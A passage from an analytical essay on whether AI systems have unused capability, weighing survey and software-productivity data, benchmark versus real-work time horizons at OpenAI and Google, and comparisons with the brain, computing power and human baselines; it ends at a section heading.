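The usual reply to Evans is that organisations change slowly. OpenAI compares AI with steam engines and semiconductors, whose largest economic benefits came from widespread everyday use rather than from the invention itself. A firm may need to change who does what, who checks the work and which software it uses before a better model makes much difference. On this view, light use today is weak evidence of how useful the technology will be. But this is hard to test unless supporters of the view say how long the change should take, or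 which firms should benefit first.

### More firms use agents, but no more report a profit from them

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI at their organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted the results by each country's contribution to world GDP. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers with those from a year earlier.

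The share of organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% among those with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at about 22% among smaller ones. The share of all respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes) also stayed the same, at 37%. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

This is a problem for anyone who equates more use with more benefit, though the survey is too coarse to show that agents bring no profit. The 37% counts organisations with any contribution to profit, so it would not change if a company's gain grew from 1% of profit to 4%. The share of "high performers" also stayed at about 6%, but that group includes only organisations that report a significant benefit and attribute at least 5% of profit to AI, so it would miss the same gain. And the growth in agents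 was in large organisations, while the profit figure covers organisations of every size.

The high performers offer some support for the view that organisations change slowly. Nearly three quarters of them say they have fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concludes that the limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. The redesign may have produced the profits, but well-run companies may also be better at both redesigning work and making profits. The sample includes only 92 high performers, and McKinsey has an interest in this conclusion because it advises companies on reorganisation.

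Cost is another reason for light use, separate from skill and product design. About one in five respondents to the survey said that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. These organisations may know what a model could do but have decided it isn't worth the money.

### Far more code, slightly more software

Software is a better test because developers have adopted AI heavily and leave a public record of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, for their May working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output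 changed.

They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone on a whole task. The table shows the estimated output of developers who adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

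| Stage of production | Output with all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when it is ready. In their model, suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

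G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it almost no further.

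These developers had adopted AI and were producing far more code, so light use is a poor explanation for the small rise in releases. But some ability could still be going unused at the review stage. The estimate of σ fits two explanations of the bottleneck there. Current models may be able to review code reliably but not be allowed to by companies, which would make the review stage part of the overhang. Or the models may make too many mistakes to review code, in which case human reviewers are making up for a real limit.

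The results for use of new software are weaker still. The number of new applications has broadly risen since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could be important, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI.

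An earlier measurement suggests the same thing. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the summary published with their data, this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written anyway.

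Results from inside an AI company support the overhang view more strongly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which uses its own models heavily. METR estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Other organisations might therefore get much more from AI if they used it as intensively. But Anthropic has unreleased models and far more computing power than most of its customers, so they can't get all of the same gains.

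### Testing two models on the same research task

All of these studies compare people who chose how much to use AI. Random assignment would avoid this self-selection, but it has become hard to find people who will work without AI. In February 2026, METR reported that many developers were refusing to join its experiment because they didn't want to give up AI. Those who expected the largest benefit were probably the least willing to join, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

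METR tried another design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study dated 30 November 2026. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Nobody had to work without AI, and the script's running time is an objective measure of the result.

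Testing a single task limits how widely results from this design apply, because people do different work once they have better tools. METR argued in May that AI speeds up people's old tasks less than their new ones, and that the gain in value falls somewhere between the two speedups. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding and four hours in meetings, and AI makes coding four times faster. Her old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6. If she keeps the same timetable and does four times as much coding, her new day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.5. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the same problem for comparisons between successive models.

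The pilot also varies the model rather than how well people use it. If people did much better with Fable 5, that would show a stronger model can help its users without special training. If they did about equally well with both models, they might have failed to use Fable 5's extra ability, or the script might have left little room for improvement. To measure the overhang directly, an experimenter could give everyone the same model and train a randomly chosen half to use it. If the trained half did better, the difference would be ability the others had left unused.

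## The view that test scores already overstate usable ability

Training people to use a model better only helps if the model has unused ability, and sceptics think test scores exaggerate how much it has. When a model scores well on a benchmark but does badly in ordinary work, they see little reason to blame the user, because the model may never have had the ability that the score suggested.

### Tests favour work that is easy to check

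Scoring a model on hundreds of tasks requires clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, describes most benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, unlike much of the work people do. A manager who asks why customers are leaving, for example, may not know what a good answer looks like until she sees one.

Training, like testing, favours tasks that a program can mark. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that reasoning models have improved particularly on problems with easily verifiable answers. Suppose a model can do 90% of the tasks that a program can mark and 40% of the rest, and a job is one-third the first kind. The model would score 90% on a benchmark made up only of tasks that a program can mark, but it could do only about 57% of the job.

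### Three ways a score can be too high

One cause is test material in the training data. Suppose a model could solve half of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but it saw a fifth of them, with the answers, during training. If it gets all of those right and half of the others, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The extra ten points don't reflect ability that a better prompt or scaffold could put to use, and they would disappear on new questions.

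A model can also score well without doing the task. Coding benchmarks usually run automatic tests on the model's changes to a program, but a change can pass those tests and still be hard to maintain, or break something they don't cover. According to the title of a March 2026 note listed in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), software projects would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use, which makes the problem worse.

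Finally, a model may succeed too rarely for anyone to depend on it. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs tested AI systems on online freelance projects. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At the later rate, a client would still have to reject about five projects in six.

How high a success rate has to be depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a person needs H hours to do a task and R hours to review a model's attempt, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, delegating takes R + (1 − p)H hours on average. This is less than H only if

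p > R/H

At a success rate of 16.1%, delegating saves time only if reviewing the result takes less than about a sixth of the time a person would need to do the work. This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. The success rate needed to make delegating worthwhile is higher if some mistakes get through and do harm, and can be lower if failed attempts are partly usable.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

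The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at tasks that AI companies' own researchers had given to agents, rather than freelance projects that researchers had assembled into a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can complete in real work, and that the exaggeration is growing.

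Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models reliably, so he uses horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores. He also uses the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress. The table shows how many times longer these horizons are than the ones he gives for real work at OpenAI and Google.

| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
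|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the matching model | 33× | 41× |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111× | 114× |
| ECI estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133× | 177× |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 gives a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google.

The first row is the fairest comparison, because it matches the models. The last row compares each company's agents with the best model available, which may be a different one. The *AI 2027* row tests a forecast, which can be wrong even if test scores are accurate. A ratio of 33 is very large, but it compares an extrapolation with a company's estimate, and nobody has measured either side directly on the same tasks.

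Naam thinks benchmarks are biased towards cut-and-dried tasks because they have to be scored mechanically, and he credits METR with working on the problem, including in its capability update of November 2026. He takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report on the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

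### What OpenAI counts as a success

OpenAI explained its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent judges whether each task that a researcher delegated succeeded or failed. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a human would take, whereas METR timed people with relevant expertise on its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are too low or too high, its time horizon will be wrong by the same factor.

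OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, so its figures, like benchmarks, favour work with a clear result. If agents do worse on the omitted tasks, their true success rate is lower than the published one, which would strengthen Naam's case.

In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own, so a task that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher doesn't count as a success, even if the agent saved the researcher most of a day.

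Success in the November update varies widely by type of work. The figures for answering technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
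| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

This doesn't quite fit the sceptics' explanation. Code is easier to check automatically than most work, yet writing code for the systems that run models has the lowest rate, so ease of checking can't be the only factor. These systems are large and internal to OpenAI, so an agent may lack knowledge that the company's engineers have. The tasks may also take longer than checking on a training run.

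### The choice of success rate

Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the 80% threshold. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures shows why. Assume that success falls with task length along a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the success rate on tasks that take a person t hours, and b measures how fast success falls each time task length doubles. Treating the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours gives two points for each month, just enough to draw a curve. The last two rows of the table come from those curves.

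| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute horizon at 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, so his figure for OpenAI looks reasonable. But the horizon at 50% success is about eight times as long, and it more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the 50% horizon on software and research tests grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved at real work nearly as fast as the best models had improved on tests a year earlier, but they reached two hours about 14 months later.

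Two data points are a weak basis for a curve. Changing the 35% by one percentage point in either direction moves the October horizon at 80% success to 13 or 20 minutes, so the small rise since March may not be real. The horizons at 50% success are less sensitive to such changes.

The better threshold depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a researcher can check a three-hour task in ten minutes. If checking takes two hours, that agent isn't useful, and the 80% horizon is the better guide.

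According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have delegated a different mix of work as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved. The shift to harder tasks would also make the gap between tests and real work appear to grow.

### The evaluators' reply

Evaluators can accept OpenAI's figures and still argue that the failures don't show a lack of ability. A benchmark usually supplies everything a task requires, but in real work an agent may fail because nobody told it about a decision made in a meeting, or because it lacks permission to restart a server. If the agent would succeed with the same information and access as a colleague, its failure is a case of unused capability.

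A task's measured length also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project could be much quicker. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, and a newcomer would need three times as long, OpenAI's 12 minutes becomes 36 minutes on METR's scale, and Naam's ratio falls from 33 to 11.

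Some real tasks are impossible for anyone, which is one of the critics' objections that Naam lists. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length can't be done. OpenAI's agents would then succeed on about 54% of the feasible tasks that take two to four hours and 41% of those that take four to eight. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes instead of 16. Combined with the threefold allowance for context, this would reduce Naam's ratio to between 5 and 6. Both adjustments use invented numbers, but they show that differences in measurement could account for a large part of the gap. The adjustments would have to be much bigger to eliminate it.

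Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed seems to support this, and Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models raises one estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. But part of the evidence is faster progress on the ECI, which combines benchmark scores, so that part can't show whether benchmarks overstate ability at work. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

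Missing context is a less convincing explanation for poor judgement. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers told the company that AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, although some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, Codex. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent with every document and permission it needs could still make these mistakes.

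The same researchers value the agents highly. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. When asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would give up 30%. These are hypothetical choices by people who work for the company that sells the agents. Still, they suggest that an agent can be very useful to a skilled supervisor even if it fails more than half of its longer tasks when working alone. A success rate measured without human help therefore understates what the agent and supervisor can do together.

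### How to separate missing ability from missing context

A company could test the two explanations on a random sample of its own tasks. Agents would attempt each task twice, once with only the original request and once with the documents, messages, tools and permissions a colleague would have. Skilled people new to the project would do the same tasks under both conditions, with a different person for each attempt. The researchers who asked for the work would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them.

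If the agents succeed on 35% of the tasks with only the request and 70% with the extra material, while the newcomers reach 75% with it, most of the shortfall came from missing context. If the agents stay near 35% with the extra material while the newcomers reach 75%, the agents lack an ability that the work requires. If neither group does well even with full context, the tasks may be impossible or the judges too strict.

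The sample should include tasks that agents originally completed as well as those they failed. If agents retry only their failures, they will get some right by luck, and that improvement could be mistaken for an effect of better context.

The experimenter also has to give the agents facts without giving them a plan. If the extra material in a company's experiment included the steps to follow, the agents' scores would partly reflect the planning of whoever wrote those steps. ASI-Bench, a recent benchmark described by Turing Post, gives models 60 research projects from 11 sciences at four levels of help, ranging from a full written procedure to just the goal and the data. Scores drop sharply without the written procedure. This drop fits the sceptics' view that clear instructions inflate test scores, but people may also do much worse without a procedure. Giving human researchers the same projects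 at the same levels of help would show how much of the drop is specific to the models.

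## Why comparisons with the brain and with human ability mislead

Giving people and AI systems the same projects can show whether a test is fair, but not what percentage of a system's ability goes unused. Calculating that percentage requires a measure of total ability, and people who want one tend to base it on the human brain or human scores. Others deny that such a total exists, so they see no fixed reserve of ability that could be idle.

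Their best argument is that ability is always ability at some task. Suppose a model's ordinary score is half its best score in mathematics and nine tenths of its best score in translation. If the two tasks count equally, the model ordinarily uses 70% of its ability. If translation counts nine times as much, because people ask for it nine times as often, the figure is 86%. The unused share is therefore 30% or 14% for the same model, depending on how the tasks are weighted. A new task or a new tool would change the figure again.

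The argument is compatible with large elicitation gaps. A tester who states the tasks, their weights and the permitted procedures can still calculate a meaningful percentage. The argument rules out only a single percentage for the whole system, the kind people have long quoted for the human brain.

### The claim that people use 10% of their brains

William James, a Harvard psychologist, used to tell audiences that people reach only a fraction of their mental potential. In his 1936 foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, the broadcaster Lowell Thomas put the fraction at 10% and attributed the figure to James, but the number was already in circulation. The psychologist Barry Beyerstein tried to trace the claim and found several possible sources. The Psychologist's *Great myths of the brain* reports that many of them rested on misinformation.

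One likely source of the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is a misunderstood technical term. According to Discover's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?*, researchers called much of the brain "silent cortex" because it stayed quiet during tasks such as walking and smelling. The same regions become active when people make decisions or recall memories. Promoters later credited the 10% figure to Einstein, probably misusing his name, according to Scientific American's *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?* In a 2002 survey in Brazil cited by The Psychologist, 59% of college-educated respondents believed the claim, as did 6% of a comparison group of 35 neuroscientists.

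Injuries provide the most direct evidence against the claim that 90% of the brain is unused. Damage to almost any area of the brain causes some loss of ability, although the loss may be subtle. If 90% of the brain did nothing, most small strokes and wounds would be harmless. An apparent exception became famous in 1980, when *Science* described a student with a mathematics degree and an IQ of 126 whose scans seemed to show hardly any cortex. He had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the skull. Reviewers of the case replied that the fluid had squeezed his brain tissue into a small space without destroying it.

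Imaging supports the same conclusion. Scans that track blood flow or glucose use show some activity in every region, even during sleep. The bright patches in a published scan usually mark where activity rose compared with another condition, so the areas around them are active too. The visual cortex, for example, is evidently active even when there is nothing to see. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites measurements in which its glucose use rose by only about 50% when people went from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering image.

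The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so natural selection should have removed large parts that did nothing. The argument depends on natural selection because energy use alone doesn't show that a neuron (a signalling cell) is doing useful work. Silent neurons use energy too. In Lennie's energy budget for the human cortex, 38% of the energy goes to maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells, and 13% goes to firing.

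Recordings from single cells are also weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers who insert fine electrodes into the brain have not found vast regions of permanently silent neurons. But they find a neuron most easily when it fires, so quiet ones are easy to miss. Lennie suspects that most studies of the visual cortex overrepresent spontaneously active cells for this reason.

Evidence from brain injuries and imaging is enough to reject the 10% claim without relying heavily on the other two arguments. James's vaguer idea still holds, since most people could learn more than they have. But learning changes the brain, so a person's potential to learn is not evidence that part of the brain was inactive beforehand.

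### Few neurons can fire strongly at once

A real finding about the brain sounds similar to the myth. Lennie estimated that the cortex's energy supply can keep fewer than 1% of its neurons strongly active at once.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. After each spike, a neuron has to pump sodium and potassium back across its membrane, which costs about 2.2 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Lennie calculated that the cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute left for this pumping, once neurons and supporting cells have maintained their resting voltage. It has about 19 billion neurons, so each can afford on average

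3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

A neuron engaged in a task fires much faster than 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie takes 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. That is about 312 times faster, so the cortex has enough energy for 1 neuron in 312 to signal strongly if all the others are silent.

This estimate is based on energy supplies, not a direct count of firing neurons. To see how far it could be wrong, Lennie tried rather extreme assumptions that all allowed more firing. They raised the average to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to send a strong signal. For strongly driven visual cortex, which is probably among the busiest parts, he estimates the share at between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25. All of these shares are well below 10%.

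Silent neurons don't show that the brain has spare capacity, because the active neurons change with the task. A neuron that is silent while someone reads may fire when she reaches for a cup. Lennie argues that the brain has to move its limited energy to whichever regions need it. Corey White, a neuropsychologist quoted in The American Scholar's *Not Enough Brain (A Webcomic)*, compares worrying about inactive neurons to complaining that only 10% of one's muscles contract while standing.

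Silent neurons also carry information, because a pattern of activity depends as much on which neurons are silent as on which ones fire. Take 100 neurons, each of which is either firing or silent. If all 100 always fire, only one pattern is possible, so it conveys no information. If exactly 3 fire, there are 161,700 ways to choose which 3, and each choice conveys about 17 bits, or almost 6 bits per firing neuron.

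With 50 of the 100 neurons firing, the number of patterns rises to about 10²⁹, or 96 bits. More activity can therefore carry more information, up to a point, but each firing neuron now conveys only about 2 bits, and the group uses nearly 17 times as much energy on firing. When spikes take a lot of energy, using few of them is more efficient. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion from the energy used in signalling, predicting that codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once save energy and get more computing from a fixed number of neurons.

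A person could not activate the brain's silent neurons by trying harder, because the brain's energy supply limits how much its neurons can fire. Lennie calculates that if neurons across the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second they would use more than the whole body does. Similarly, when an AI model activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the inactive ones are not necessarily unused capability.

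### Parameters and synapses

Another comparison is between a model's parameters and the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Lennie lists a surface area of 190,000 square millimetres for the human neocortex (the outer layer of the brain), a thickness of 2.5 millimetres and 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplying these gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so a model with a trillion parameters would have 0.3% as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses.

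It is hard to say what follows from that 0.3%, because the ratio contains no information about what either system can do. It could mean that the model is 300 times too small to match a person. If the model matches people on some task anyway, the same ratio could mean that it uses its parameters 300 times more efficiently.

The number of synapses in the brain is also uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collects earlier estimates that range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. By those estimates, the trillion-parameter model has between 0.01% and 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

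A parameter is a number that scales a signal, and neuroscientists often summarise a synapse with a similar number, its weight, which is the expected effect of a spike on the receiving neuron. But a synapse's weight changes on several timescales as the brain works, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed while it answers. Lennie assumes that about half of all spikes fail to cross a synapse. Carlsmith describes other kinds of signalling that a count of synapses leaves out, such as direct electrical connections and chemicals that diffuse between cells.

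Counting a brain's neurons and connections reveals little about how it works. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and researchers could not tell from the map what each connection does.

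### Computing power and brain activity

Carlsmith himself was asking about computing power. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know when AI might be able to do various human tasks. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second on numbers with a floating decimal point.

The most common way to estimate the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s is to multiply the number of synapses by the average spike rate and the number of operations that each spike through a synapse is worth. Lennie's figures of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.16 spikes per second give about 5 × 10¹³ spikes through synapses each second. That is equivalent to about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if each spike through a synapse is worth one operation, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ if each is worth 1,000 to allow for complicated interactions within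 neurons.

Other methods start elsewhere. One takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole. Another uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate the most computing it could possibly do. The estimates that Carlsmith reviews cover an enormous range:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Scaling up from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
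| Synapses and spike rates | 10¹⁶ |
| The same, with 1,000 operations per spike through a synapse | 10¹⁹ |
| Counting proteins as processors | 10²¹ |
| Simulating single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because its rows don't all use the same kind of operation. Some of the estimates also assume that neurons fire more often than Carlsmith thinks they do. He considers estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He says these numbers should be "held lightly", since neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

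Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that the computer has the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory that its processors never have to wait. He requires only that the computer turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the brain, however it does so. He estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be much more than the minimum.

He uses a bridge as an analogy. Someone who knows of a single brick bridge across a river can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need only 20,000. If the old bridge is made of steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it makes little sense until she says what the new bridge has to do. Carlsmith makes the same point about the brain. He distinguishes several meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" and finds problems with each.

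Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is too wide to give a useful percentage. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has 1% of the brain's computing power at the top of the range and 10,000% at the bottom. Even a precise figure wouldn't show how much capability is unused, because computing power alone doesn't give a machine abilities. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, but it can't read a sentence without a trained model. Somebody would have to create that software first, so the hardware doesn't contain an unused ability to read.

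The brain may still be a better guide to the minimum computing power a task needs than the bridge comparison suggests. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, a computer would need roughly as much computing power as the brain to do those tasks. Engineers would then know how powerful a machine to build, but a machine that powerful could still have bad software, good software whose abilities testers fail to bring out, or neither problem.

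### Which people set the human score

Test scores at least measure the same thing for people and machines, but "human level" can refer to an average person, an expert or the best result from a group. Whether a model reaches human level can depend on which of these is used.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in 2025, its human test-takers averaged 60%, though each task had been solved by at least two people. A model that scored 80% would beat the average test-taker but fall 20 points short of the group's combined 100%. A single person might not be able to score 100%, because different people may have solved different tasks.

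A group's best result is a human version of pass@k. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a given puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Comparing that result with a model's average over single attempts gives the people several tries and the model one. The group's result does show that the puzzles are solvable, which is a good reason for a benchmark's creators to publish it.

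Expertise raises the baseline only if the experts work under reasonable conditions. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which researchers took 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they would write for their own patients.

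Comparisons can also overestimate human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For example, someone might say that a model doesn't really understand arithmetic because it makes mistakes with long sums, forgetting that most people do too. Testing people on the same sums would be a good remedy.

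The value of a human baseline therefore depends on details that a single number leaves out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological risks, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers should justify summarising the human results with anything other than an average or the measure they used for the model. Those without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. Following the standard would reveal both problems above, since readers could see that one score came from the best of a group, or that the experts were posting on a forum. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue more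 generally that claims about what algorithms can do need support from rigorous human tests.

Human performance, even when measured well, neither limits what a machine can do nor shows how much ability it leaves unused. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers far better than people do in their heads. If experts score 90% on a test and a model scores 50%, the model may be unable to do any better. If the model scores 95%, it has outscored the experts but could still have ability that the test failed to bring out. To find out whether a model has unused ability, a tester has to run the same model under better conditions.

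### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes distinguishing between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Psychologists used this distinction long before AI to compare adults with infants and people with other animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. For example, an English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

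Infants show how performance can hide competence. They drop their toys without any apparent concern for gravity, but they have poor control of their hands, so they may still expect objects to fall. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which they only had to watch, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. This apparent surprise suggests they had expected the objects to fall.

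Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees can't form the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nim's failure to master the grammar is much better evidence for that conclusion than chimpanzees' failure to speak, though it isn't proof, because another obstacle could have remained.

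AI systems have obstacles of their own. Firestone concentrates on programs that classify images, which can label a meaningless pattern "armadillo". A person would call the same picture noise, but many of these programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. A fairer test might give people the same list and ask which label fits best. Firestone recommends three approaches: put machine-like limits on people, as in this test, put human-like limits on machines, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

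Evaluators make the same kind of adjustment when they improve a model's prompts and tools. ARC Prize removed an obstacle when it let GPT-6 Astra keep its private reasoning between moves, and the model's score rose. If the score had stayed the same, the loss of that reasoning would have been a poor explanation for the model's failures.

Competence is a poor measure of total capability, though it may sound like the fixed reserve that the critics deny. Firestone describes it as the rules and states behind an ability, "often in idealized terms". For example, English grammar allows sentences of any length, and only limited memory stops people from understanding them. If competence covers infinitely many sentences and a person will understand only finitely many in her life, the share of her competence that she uses is zero, however well she speaks English.

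The distinction also lets someone who wants to believe in a hidden ability blame any failure on an unidentified obstacle. The claim is testable only if they name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. It also matters whether anyone can remove the obstacle in practice. A person can use a pen to work through a sentence too long to hold in her head, but an ability that would appear only with unlimited memory is of no practical use.

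### Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps

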